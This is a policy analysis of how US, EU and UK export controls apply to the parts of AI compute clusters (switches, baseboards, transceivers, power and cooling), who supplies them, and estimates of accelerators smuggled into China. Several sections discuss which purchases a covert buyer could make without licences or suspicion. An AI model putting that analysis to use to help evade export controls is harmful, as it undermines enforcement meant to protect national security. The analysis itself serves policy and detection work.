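Chinese companies have had access to InfiniBand. DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2, built in 2021, used it throughout. Either the equipment needed no licence or someone obtained one, and licensing does not seem to have been much of an obstacle at the time.

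Optical transceivers contain lasers and electronics, so the exemption for passive connections probably does not cover them. But a transceiver only converts signals and does not itself join computers, so 4A003.g is a poor fit. An exporter would more naturally assess it as telecommunications equipment, and the result would depend on the transceiver model.

The European Union and the United Kingdom have the same 2.0-gigabyte entry under the same number. All three took it from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. An EU exporter needs an authorisation to send a listed item anywhere outside the Union, although general authorisations cover close allies. The American accelerator entry, 3A090, is a national measure outside Wassenaar.

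### NVSwitch chips and empty baseboards

The law is less clear about the links inside a server. An NVSwitch chip can add numbers, but far too slowly to reach the lowest TPP in entry 3A090, which corresponds to 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An NVSwitch chip sold alone also falls outside entry 4A090, which applies only to equipment that contains a controlled accelerator.

Paragraph 3A991.p most directly fits the switch chip on the H100 baseboard. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) reproduces the paragraph's 2022 wording, which covers otherwise unlisted chips that exchange at least 150 gigabytes a second with other chips. The switch chip handles at least 1,600 gigabytes a second (eight modules × four links × 50). On this reading, exporting the chip to an ordinary Chinese buyer would need no licence, because 3A991.p has only an anti-terrorism control.

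The export rules can also be read as requiring a license for NVSwitch chips. Entry 4A003 covers powerful computers, and its heading includes components "specially designed" for them. An NVSwitch chip has hardly any use outside such computers. No entry names the chip, so whether it needs a license depends on how Nvidia or BIS has classified it.

Export rules are more likely to cover an empty baseboard. Entry 4A003.c covers assemblies specially designed to combine processors into a group above 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure based mainly on 64-bit arithmetic. It also applies to boards shipped separately. An H100 module performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so eight perform about 272 trillion. Even with the lower of the formula's two weights, 0.3, eight modules come to about 82 weighted teraflops. A board built to hold eight H100s therefore seems to need a licence for export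 to China even with no modules on it, though an exception may apply, with terms that depend on the destination.

The switch trays of an NVL72 could fall under 4A003.g, depending on whether the rack counts as one computer. Each NVLink connection in the rack carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, well above the entry's limit. If the rack is one computer, those connections are internal and exempt, but if every compute tray is a separate computer, they are external and the entry could apply.

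The table gives the most natural reading of the entries for a civilian buyer in China that is not on any list of restricted companies. An official classification could differ where an entry allows more than one reading.

| Part | Closest entry | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, as a card or module | 3A090 | Yes |
| Baseboard, server or rack with accelerators | 4A090 or a .z paragraph | Yes |
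| Empty baseboard for eight H100s | 4A003.c | Probably |
| NVSwitch chip alone | 3A991.p, or 4A003 as a component | Unclear |
| InfiniBand switch | 4A003.g | Yes, if specially designed for clusters |
| Ethernet switch | Telecommunications or encryption entries | Depends on the model |
| Network card | Exempt from 4A003.g; encryption entries may apply | Often not |
| Optical transceiver | Telecommunications entries | Depends on the model |
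| Server without accelerators | 4A994 | Usually not |
| Transformers, generators and chillers | Usually EAR99 | Usually not |

Servers without accelerators can usually be exported without a licence, because a note in the eCFR lifts the requirement for computers of up to 70 weighted teraflops, except for exports to a few embargoed countries. A server with two general-purpose processors is well below that limit. This group includes ordinary PCIe servers, which are all that a buyer of PCIe cards needs.

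The export control entry for cooling, 3A003, covers only systems that spray an insulating fluid directly onto electronic parts. The cold plates and coolant distribution units in current AI racks don't work this way, so the entry doesn't cover them.

### Rules about the buyer and the purpose

A product that can normally go to China without a licence may still need one for a particular project. Under a rule BIS created in October 2022, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a listed item will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau. A year later BIS extended the rule to every country under an American arms embargo (its group D:5).

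BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Racks six and a half feet high would fill that volume on about 6,400 square feet of floor. About 2,900 H100s would meet the 64-bit threshold.

The item list in the 2022 rule covers some network equipment. It includes computers, assemblies and components under 4A003, 4A994, 5A002 and 5A992, and chips under 3A991. NVSwitch chips, and many InfiniBand switches and encrypting Ethernet switches, would therefore need a licence if the seller knew they were for such a machine. The list leaves out telecommunications equipment without encryption, and power and cooling equipment that falls under no entry.

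This is probably the broadest American control on the other parts of a cluster, but it depends on what the seller knows, and a buyer who wants to keep a cluster secret will not describe it. It also covers only clusters above a certain size. A cluster of 2,048 H100s performs about 137 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second, which is below both of the rule's performance thresholds. The accelerators would still need a licence, but someone who had already obtained them illicitly could order switches for a cluster of that size without triggering this rule.

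The Entity List restricts exports to foreign companies and institutions that BIS names, such as the Chinese server maker Inspur, which has been on it since 2023. Exporters usually need a licence to send a listed company anything that comes under American rules, even an EAR99 power supply, so it hardly matters which export-control entry covers a piece of network equipment. The list has no effect on a company that nobody has identified.

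BIS also tells exporters which warning signs to look for, and it added five in October 2023. A seller who ignores a warning sign may later be treated as having known about a violation. The bureau's May 2025 guidance on a data centre's power, cooling and space helps sellers judge orders for chips. It is much less useful for judging orders for switches, although a customer who buys thousands of InfiniBand ports and no accelerators might be just as suspicious.

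### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 BIS made it easier for China to buy some of the accelerators themselves. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. According to the Compute Law Blog, the change covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and only when they are exported directly from the United States.

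Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, since it has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The Blackwell B200 does not, because its TPP is 36,000. Neither condition covers the links between chips, and the H200 module has the full 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth that the 2022 rule was meant to keep out of China.

The Federal Register text also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers, and requires the buyer to screen its own customers so that forbidden parties do not gain remote access. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) connects the policy to President Trump's December 2025 announcement, under which the United States would receive a 25% payment.

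If Chinese companies receive H200 modules on baseboards under licence, then baseboards, spare parts and people who know how to run them will be more common in China, and an inspector could infer less from finding any of these. The size of this effect depends on how many licences BIS grants.

The administration withdrew a draft rule with worldwide scope in March 2026. The rule that eventually followed, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and deals mainly with remote access. It requires a licence for accelerators that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

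The threshold in the remote-access rule is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. TPP measures only arithmetic, so accelerators in separate servers count as much as accelerators in one fast cluster. The rule applies to 3A090 (apart from separate memory), 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It does not cover a switch that contains no accelerators.

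The rule's threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This could include digital links between distant sites, so several small sites that train one model together over the internet might count as one. It is debatable whether sites that synchronize only every few hundred steps work as "a unified whole", and BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

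The rule also covers later changes of use, so a foreign data centre that buys accelerators for permitted customers needs a licence once it starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it is now a warning sign if a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, and the exporter has to resolve this before shipping.

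Exporters now also need licences to send accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Before the rule, licence requirements covered about 40 countries, as well as companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the five countries, buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

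## Who makes the network, power and cooling equipment, and who can buy it unnoticed?

A licence rule slows buyers only if they must buy from a seller who obeys it. A few of the parts in a cluster have only one seller in the world, but most have dozens, and Chinese firms are often among the largest. An order also stands out less when many ordinary customers buy the same thing. The table lists some of the larger makers.

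| Part | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboards and NVSwitch chips | Nvidia (US) | None |
| Servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro (US); Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan) | Inspur, Lenovo, H3C, xFusion |
| InfiniBand switches | Nvidia | None of similar size |
| Ethernet switches | Arista, Cisco, Nvidia, HPE (US); Accton (Taiwan); Celestica (Canada) | Huawei, H3C, Ruijie, ZTE |
| Ethernet switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco (US) | Huawei, Centec |
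| Fast network cards | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Intel (US) | Huawei and several start-ups |
| Optical transceivers | Coherent, Lumentum, Applied Optoelectronics (US) | Innolight, Eoptolink, HG Genuine, Accelink |
| Lasers for transceivers | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom (US); Mitsubishi Electric, Sumitomo (Japan) | Yuanjie |
| Signal-processing chips for transceivers | Broadcom, Marvell (US) | None of similar size |
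| Transformers and switchgear | Hitachi Energy, ABB (Switzerland); Siemens Energy (Germany); Schneider Electric (France); GE Vernova, Eaton (US); Hyosung (South Korea) | TBEA, China XD, Chint |
| Backup generators | Caterpillar, Cummins (US); Rolls-Royce (UK) | Weichai, Yuchai |
| Liquid cooling | Vertiv, nVent (US); Schneider Electric; Delta, AVC (Taiwan) | Envicool, Sugon |
| Chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls (US); Daikin (Japan) | Gree, Midea |

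Two cluster sizes help in judging an order for this equipment. A large cluster of 50,000 H100s with a full-bandwidth network uses about 3,900 64-port switches, up to 300,000 transceivers and about 88 megawatts of electricity. A small cluster of 2,048 H100s uses 96 switches, about 8,200 transceivers and 3.6 megawatts.

### Baseboards and servers

Nvidia controls almost all of the supply of baseboards for its modules and sells the boards to server makers. The boards are useful only for holding accelerators, so the legal market consists of companies that buy AI servers. Those companies receive their boards with the modules already mounted and need only a few spares, so an order for thousands of empty boards would look odd to Nvidia, whoever placed it.

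China is in a slightly better position than other covert buyers. Its companies bought H800 servers legally until the rules changed in October 2023, so the country already has many eight-module machines and engineers who know them. States without an electronics industry and small private groups have neither.

Ordinary servers are easier to buy unnoticed. Manufacturers sell more than ten million a year, and the large cluster needs 6,250. Fewer servers with eight full-size slots are sold, but film studios, engineering firms and universities buy them too. In 2026 a buyer's main difficulty is the price of memory, which has risen steeply because AI companies are buying so much of what Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make. That raises the cost of a covert cluster but doesn't make the purchase easier to notice.

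### InfiniBand and the conditions on Mellanox

Nvidia is also nearly the only maker of InfiniBand switches, a position it got by buying Mellanox, an Israeli company, for about $7 billion. The purchase needed approval from China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which took about a year and approved it with conditions in April 2020. Nvidia had to keep supplying China with its accelerators and Mellanox's network equipment on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could not make customers buy the two together, and it had to keep each compatible with other companies' products. After six years Nvidia could ask the regulator to lift the conditions.

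In December 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had kept to these terms. In September 2025, during trade talks between the United States and China, it announced a preliminary finding, with few details, that Nvidia had broken both the terms and China's antimonopoly law. American export controls forbid Nvidia to sell its best accelerators in China, so it can hardly satisfy both governments on accelerators. But it could still sell much of its network equipment there, and a supplier under orders not to discriminate among Chinese customers has less room to turn one away on suspicion.

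InfiniBand is also used outside AI. About half of the machines on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers use it, and their owners include weather services, universities, oil companies and car makers. A supercomputer with 2,048 servers, each with one 400-gigabit port, needs the same 96 switches as the small cluster. An order of that size from a research institute would look normal in most countries with a science budget.

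An order for a large cluster is harder to explain. Only a few dozen organisations have reason to buy thousands of InfiniBand switches at once, nearly all of them to connect accelerators, and Nvidia can compare the order with the accelerators it has sold to the same customer. All three kinds of covert buyer face this problem, but China has some protection because its large domestic AI industry uses the equipment openly. Chinese engineers have also built their own interconnects, including the one in Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016.

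### Ethernet switches and network cards

A buyer who wants to avoid Nvidia can use Ethernet, as Meta and OpenAI do on their largest clusters. Many companies assemble Ethernet switches, but only a few design the fastest chips inside them. Broadcom is the leader. In *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, Vallo, an analyst at the French market research firm Yole Group, counts switch chips among the parts of the industry where the United States is ahead.

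Chinese cloud companies have relied on those chips. ByteDance built its MegaScale network on Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, which handles 25.6 terabits a second, enough for 64 ports of 400 gigabits each. Alibaba's HPN network used switches with a single 51.2-terabit chip. At the time, only American companies were selling chips of that class in quantity.

Chinese companies also design switch chips. Huawei makes its own designs, and Centec, a company in Suzhou, has announced a chip that matches the Tomahawk 4's 25.6 terabits per second. In principle, a Chinese buyer could build the 64-port design from domestic switches without losing bandwidth. However, Centec has been on the American Entity List since March 2023, which makes it harder to get foreign design software and manufacturing, and it does not publish how many of its fastest chips it delivers. The Chinese factories that can make such a chip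 also have to make accelerators. A large Chinese cluster would therefore probably contain some American switch chips, at least for now, and a shortage of them would push its designers towards older chips and more switches.

Companies spend more than $40 billion a year on Ethernet switches. Bernstein's cost breakdown implies that an 88-megawatt site would need roughly $90 million worth, since it puts the cost of a gigawatt at $35 billion and the switches' share at about 3%. That breakdown is for racks of newer accelerators, and switches for H100 servers could easily cost twice as much, but that would still be less than half a percent of annual sales.

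Such an order is unremarkable for China, or for a company acting against a government with a large technology sector, because a cloud provider, a bank or a telephone operator might buy the same models. In a country with few data centres, telephone companies could plausibly want 96 fast switches in a year, but 3,900 would be far out of proportion to anything they run, and the foreign makers would know it.

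Network cards are easier to buy unnoticed. The large cluster needs about 50,000 if each accelerator has its own. Ordinary servers use millions of 25 and 100 gigabit cards, so no seller would notice an order of that size. The market for cards of 400 gigabits and above is smaller. Nvidia leads it, and most customers buy the cards to connect accelerators. A buyer worried about attracting attention could accept slower cards, as DeepSeek did on its first large cluster.

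### Transceivers and the parts inside them

Chinese companies make most of the world's optical transceivers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts their share at nearly two-thirds of units and about 60% of revenue. The largest maker, Zhongji Innolight, had about 27% of revenue in 2025, followed by the American company Coherent with 17%.

Innolight has since pulled further ahead. Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that counts optical components for data centres as a whole, puts Innolight's sales at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That was 34% of the $7.7 billion market, up from 25% a year earlier. Eoptolink, also Chinese, sold $1.1 billion. Applied Optoelectronics, one of the American companies that might replace them, sold $81 million.

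Chinese makers are stronger still in the fastest optical modules. Innolight and Eoptolink together have more than 60% of the market at 800 gigabits and above, according to figures from research firm LightCounting cited in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. The Star's *From optical modules to chips* (2026), which has the tone of Chinese state media, gives Innolight alone 50–70% of the 1.6-terabit segment in 2025.

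China supplies a smaller share of the parts inside the modules than of the modules themselves. Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* describes how a module works. A signal-processing chip cleans up the electrical signal from the switch, and a laser sends it into the fibre as light. A photodetector turns incoming light into a faint current, which an amplifier strengthens and the signal-processing chip reads. A small controller runs the other parts. The laser is a chip of indium phosphide, because silicon gives off energy mostly as heat rather than light.

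Chinese makers of optical modules buy most of the hard-to-make parts abroad. According to Counterpoint Research, the signal-processing chips come from Broadcom and Marvell, and many of the lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. If the United States and Japan stopped those sales, Chinese output of fast modules would fall sharply. American cloud companies would also suffer immediately, because they are the main customers of the Chinese maker Innolight. The Next Web reports that Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026.

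China can also reduce this dependence. Linear pluggable optics, a newer type of module, leave out the signal-processing chip and rely on the switch or network card to do its work. Vallo expects these modules to take over some short, well-controlled links inside data centres, and longer links to keep needing the chip. Another design, silicon photonics, puts much of the optical circuitry on an ordinary silicon chip and uses fewer and simpler lasers. Vallo warns that it moves the shortage to those lasers and to packaging.

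Chinese laser production is growing fast from a small base. *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026), from Taiwan's UDN, covers the fourth expansion in one year by Yuanjie, a Chinese maker of laser chips. Its revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was 1.6 billion yuan, more than four times the figure a year earlier. In November a single customer ordered high-power laser chips worth 1.7 billion yuan. Yuanjie could not replace the foreign suppliers if they stopped selling tomorrow, but its orders suggest that large module makers now trust its products.

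Lasers are the scarcest component worldwide. In 2025 demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded its capacity by roughly 30%, so the company rationed them among its main customers, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). UDN says leading laser makers have orders into 2028. Vallo attributes the shortage mainly to limited factory capacity for lasers good enough for large data centres, and less to the supply of raw indium phosphide wafers. Finished modules are arriving faster, at least for favoured customers. The Star reports that delivery times for North American buyers have fallen from 12 weeks to eight or fewer.

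Rationing of this kind hurts a buyer without a long-standing account more than it hurts Google, but it doesn't make that buyer conspicuous. Vallo puts 2025 shipments of modules at 400 gigabits and above at more than 55 million, or about 150,000 a day. The large cluster's 300,000 modules equal two days of world output, and the small cluster's 8,200 equal about an hour and twenty minutes. Revenue from data-centre optics was over $18 billion that year, or around $330 a module, so the larger order would cost about $100 million.

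China's advantage here is greater than it appears from the totals. Counterpoint Research says Chinese cloud companies mostly use 100- and 400-gigabit modules because export controls keep them from getting the densest accelerators. H100 servers use 400-gigabit ports, so the operator of a covert H100 cluster in China would buy the same modules as lawful operators, from domestic makers with no duty to report the sales to a foreign government.

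A state without an electronics industry has to import its transceiver modules, but it can choose among makers in several countries. An order for eight thousand would pass as an upgrade of a national telephone network or a few commercial data centres, but three hundred thousand would attract notice unless the country already had a sizeable cloud industry. For a company hiding from its own government, the number matters less than having a plausible reason to buy them. Any data-centre operator can order transceivers, but a firm with no known data centre would have to explain why it wanted them.

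### The American draft ban

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. The officials behind the ban fear that China could use the transceivers to steal data, plant malicious software or shut down American data centres.

According to Quinn, such a ban would rest on the FCC's authority over electronic devices that give off radio waves, even as a side effect. A 2021 law forbids the FCC to authorise new equipment on its Covered List of security risks. In July the commission adopted rules that extend this to certain components, including transceivers, but only if a company on the list made them. Innolight and Eoptolink are not on it. The FCC could add the two by name or list foreign-made transceivers as a category, as it has done with drones, routers, power inverters and robots. It counted those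 products as foreign if they were made outside the United States or had too little American content, so a rule aimed at China could also cover transceivers from Thailand or Japan.

The category approach has exemptions. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) says that models the FCC has already authorised stay legal, and that makers can get conditional approval if they disclose their ownership and supply chain and present a plan to move production to the United States. Seventy-one companies had such approvals by late November, and the average review time had fallen from 40 days to 24.

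The argument that transceivers are a security risk is weak for spying but stronger for sabotage. A transceiver stores none of the data that passes through it, and Quinn points out that large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the module. Cignal AI adds that a transceiver has no management connection of its own to the outside. A tampered module could corrupt or drop traffic, though nobody has publicly documented an instance.

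American buyers have fought the plan. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco joined Microsoft at a White House meeting where executives said that compliance could take up to a decade, according to *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Cignal AI sees assembly and testing as the main obstacle, because most high-end lasers already come from outside China, and expects other manufacturers to need years to replace the Chinese factories. The research firm TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies have about 56% of the world's capacity for making these modules in 2026, I-Connect007 reports.

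One compromise would limit the potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear to modules of 3.2 terabits a second. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* says production of these modules is not expected to grow until 2028, which would give American makers time to expand.

Three people told Reuters that, as of mid-November, the administration was still moving ahead with the measure but could still drop it. UDN reported at the start of December that the FCC had not formally listed transceivers. Cignal AI said in August that it did not expect the ban to last and left its forecasts unchanged.

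China could respond by restricting exports of indium phosphide, as the American companies warned the White House. It also has power over the supply of rare earths, which makers of some optical parts need. Cignal AI calls the situation mutually assured destruction, but says the United States has limited leverage and couldn't respond if China withheld key components.

A ban on imports to the United States would not keep transceivers from a covert buyer, and it might help one. If Innolight lost its American customers, it would have spare capacity to supply buyers in China and other countries, and less reason to tell American investigators where its modules had gone. Anyone who hopes to learn about hidden clusters from transceiver makers would therefore benefit if those companies kept some American business.

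### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best evidence of how far China can replace foreign parts. Introduced in 2025, it joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 Huawei CPUs into one scale-up network. It takes up 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for switches. Each Ascend does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths of an H100's rate, so Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

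Copper cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so Huawei used optical links. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, counted 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits each in one system. Each accelerator has seven links for the scale-up network, with a transceiver at both ends, which makes 384 × 7 × 2 = 5,376. The scale-out network uses the other 1,536, or four per accelerator, which brings the total to 18 per accelerator. An NVL72 needs none for its scale-up network because it uses copper cables there.

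These are linear modules, which have no signal-processing chip, the part for which Chinese makers depend most on Broadcom and Marvell. Huawei could leave the chip out because it designs the switches at the other end of the link.

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much power as an NVL72 for the same arithmetic. SemiAnalysis put the whole system at about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for an NVL72 on the same basis. The CloudMatrix does about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and the NVL72 about 180. The transceivers account for only part of the difference in efficiency. If each draws between 6 and 10 watts, together they use 41 to 69 kilowatts, or 7–12% of the CloudMatrix's total. Most of the rest of the gap comes from less efficient accelerators.

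China can afford the extra electricity that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses. Enough NVL72s to match one CloudMatrix's arithmetic speed would draw about 240 kilowatts, some 320 kilowatts less than the CloudMatrix does. Over a year of continuous running, the difference comes to 2.8 gigawatt-hours, or about $220,000 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Press reports in 2025 put the CloudMatrix's price at about $8 million, so the extra electricity costs around 3% of the purchase price each year, a small expense for a government that wants the computing power.

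The foreign content in CloudMatrix was mostly in the accelerators. SemiAnalysis reported that many of the 910C's processor dies came from TSMC in Taiwan and much of its memory from Samsung in South Korea. Chinese companies made the switches, racks, cabling and transceivers, though the transceivers may have contained foreign lasers. For a country with China's factories, the network was therefore easier to supply than the accelerators.

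Huawei's equipment can't replace every missing Nvidia part. Its scale-up network works with Ascend accelerators and can't connect Nvidia modules, which communicate over NVLink, so a covert buyer with H100 modules still needs Nvidia's baseboards. Huawei and its suppliers could provide the parts outside the server: Ethernet switches, transceivers, fibre and power equipment.

China's own demand for transceivers has also become large. Huawei said in September 2025 that it had deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix systems. Together they contain about two million transceivers. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s would need 300,000, the number in 43 CloudMatrix systems. Chinese makers have supplied several times that many to Huawei alone.

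### Transformers, switchgear and backup power

Electrical equipment has the largest ordinary market. Every steelworks, railway, solar farm and town needs transformers and switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits and cuts off faults. An 88-megawatt site needs about as much of this equipment as an electric steel mill, and a 3.6-megawatt site needs two or three transformers of the size found outside a factory or hospital.

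Large transformers are slow to arrive in the West. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that American buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 for the kind that connects power stations to the grid. Makers had cut capacity while demand was flat, and then grid repairs, renewable energy and data centres all needed equipment at once. Smaller transformers arrive sooner. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists generation and transmission equipment among the weaknesses of American industry, and calls energy supply and transmission the main constraint on the growth of AI data centres outside China.

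China has the world's largest transformer industry and builds more generating capacity each year than any other country. State Grid, the larger of its two grid companies, invests more than 600 billion yuan (over $80 billion) a year. Based on Bernstein's figures, the transformers for an 88-megawatt site would cost about $150 million, less than 0.2% of that budget. An order that size would not stand out to a seller, and no foreign seller would need to know about it.

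A state that doesn't make its own transformers has to wait for them like any other buyer. The largest could take two or three years to arrive, and its accelerators would lose much of their value in that time. But its national grid company already buys from the same manufacturers, so an order for a few extra transformers would not look strange unless the country's grid was tiny. A private group would find it easier to buy transformers than to connect them unnoticed, because it has to apply to a utility for the connection, and the utility would learn from an application for 88 megawatts that somebody plans to build something big.

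A long queue can also help a covert buyer. Data-centre developers have been reserving transformers for projects that may never go ahead, so manufacturers are used to large orders from unfamiliar companies for sites that don't exist yet. Once supply catches up, such orders will become rarer and easier to notice.

An operator who can tolerate interruptions doesn't need backup power. Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce make many of the large diesel generators that data centres use, and in 2025 buyers commonly waited more than a year for the biggest. Weichai and Yuchai make comparable engines in China. Hospitals, mines, ports and telephone exchanges all buy generators, so an order below a few dozen units is unlikely to stand out. Battery orders are even less likely to, because China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and most of them go into vehicles and the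 grid.

Some developers generate their own electricity because the grid cannot supply them in time. Large gas turbines come mainly from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and by late 2025 GE Vernova's backlog stretched into 2029. All three makers have full order books and know their customers well. A covert buyer outside China who depended on large gas turbines would therefore be more exposed than one who used the grid, although smaller engines and turbines come from many more companies.

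### Cooling

Cooling equipment serves either the building or the racks. The building needs chillers or outdoor coolers, the same machines that cool office towers, hospitals and food warehouses. A large chiller removes about 3.5 megawatts of heat, so the small cluster needs about one, plus a spare. The large cluster would need two dozen at most, comparable to the plant at a big airport or a district cooling system in the Gulf. Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin sell chillers worldwide, and Gree and Midea make them in China.

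Rack equipment for liquid cooling has a much narrower market. Cold plates have to fit a particular accelerator board, and coolant distribution units sized for ten GB200 racks go almost entirely to data centres. Demand has grown quickly since Nvidia moved its main product to liquid cooling, and many firms have entered the business. Taiwanese companies such as AVC make many of the cold plates, while Vertiv and Schneider Electric are among the leaders in distribution units. China has its own suppliers, including Envicool and a subsidiary of the supercomputer maker Sugon. Lawful Chinese operators buy from them in quantity, so a hidden site in China would be one of many customers.

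A buyer in a country with few modern data centres would find it harder to hide its purchases. If it ordered several large coolant distribution units, a supplier could reasonably infer that it had, or expected to get, racks of recent accelerators. The buyer could avoid needing these units by using air-cooled H100 or H200 servers. It would then need fans, ducts and chillers, which any contractor who fits out commercial buildings can supply.

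## Have smuggled accelerators been built into large clusters?

China is the best place to see what buyers do with smuggled accelerators, because it can make or openly buy most of the other equipment a cluster needs. Several hundred thousand smuggled accelerators have probably reached the country, most of them inside complete servers. There is much less evidence that anyone has joined them into large clusters. Journalists and a security firm have traced restricted machines to Chinese companies in lots of a few dozen to a few thousand accelerators, but no public account describes how those machines are networked.

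### How many accelerators have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI calculated it in two ways, one based on accelerators that leave lawful supply chains and the other on accelerators for sale inside China.

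The first method starts from a list of publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 accelerators, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some machines may never have arrived, and raises it because investigators and journalists miss most smuggling.

The calculation can be illustrated with a middle value for each assumption. The two largest cases concern servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and accelerators imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI's ranges for the share that reached China average about three-quarters for Supermicro and half for Megaspeed, which leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents across all the cases. Multiplying by 0.8 for the accuracy of the reports gives 153,000. If a quarter of all smuggling becomes known, the total is four times that, or roughly 610,000. Epoch AI's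 full simulation, which draws many random values for each assumption, has a median of 530,000.

The detection rate is by far the most important of these assumptions. The same calculation would give 190,000 if 80% of smuggling came to light and 1.5 million if only 10% did, a range that covers almost all of Epoch AI's interval for this method. Epoch AI chose its rate partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It says the evidence does not allow a confident choice between high and low rates.

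The second method uses reporting on the Chinese market, where selling restricted accelerators is legal and sellers benefit from being easy to find. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of accelerators each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 accelerators, with an even wider interval than the first method's.

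The combined figure of 660,000 is higher than the 615,000 midpoint of the two medians because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. They may not be, because both methods rely on some of the same cases and journalism.

Two earlier estimates are similar. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 accelerators, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. In April 2025 an analyst at ChinaTalk projected 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's method, so their agreement adds little confidence.

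Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. Neither has led to a reported conviction, and prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed. Without Megaspeed, the total would fall to about 171,000.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out accelerators that Chinese companies rent in other countries. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia accelerators in data centres abroad. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026. The Chinese companies best able to run a very large cluster therefore had less reason to build one from smuggled hardware, though they may have more reason now.

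### Whole servers and loose parts

Most of the claims below are accusations. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling. At least one American case, involving 1,776 H100s, has led to a plea deal. Judging by the deal, the chips probably reached China. The number is a multiple of eight, which is consistent with the chips being on eight-module boards or in eight-module servers, but this could be a coincidence.

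Loose accelerators make up very little of the known total. Epoch AI's list contains three small smuggling cases, involving 6, 60 and 400 A100s. The six were probably loose, since they are too few to fill an eight-module baseboard. Even if the A100s in all three cases were loose, they come to about 150 H100-equivalents, or 0.05% of the list's total.

One case may be much larger. GZERO Media describes a smuggling ring in Texas that allegedly relabelled $160 million worth of Nvidia chips bound for China. "Chips" in such accounts can mean anything from single modules to servers full of them, so it is unclear what form the hardware took.

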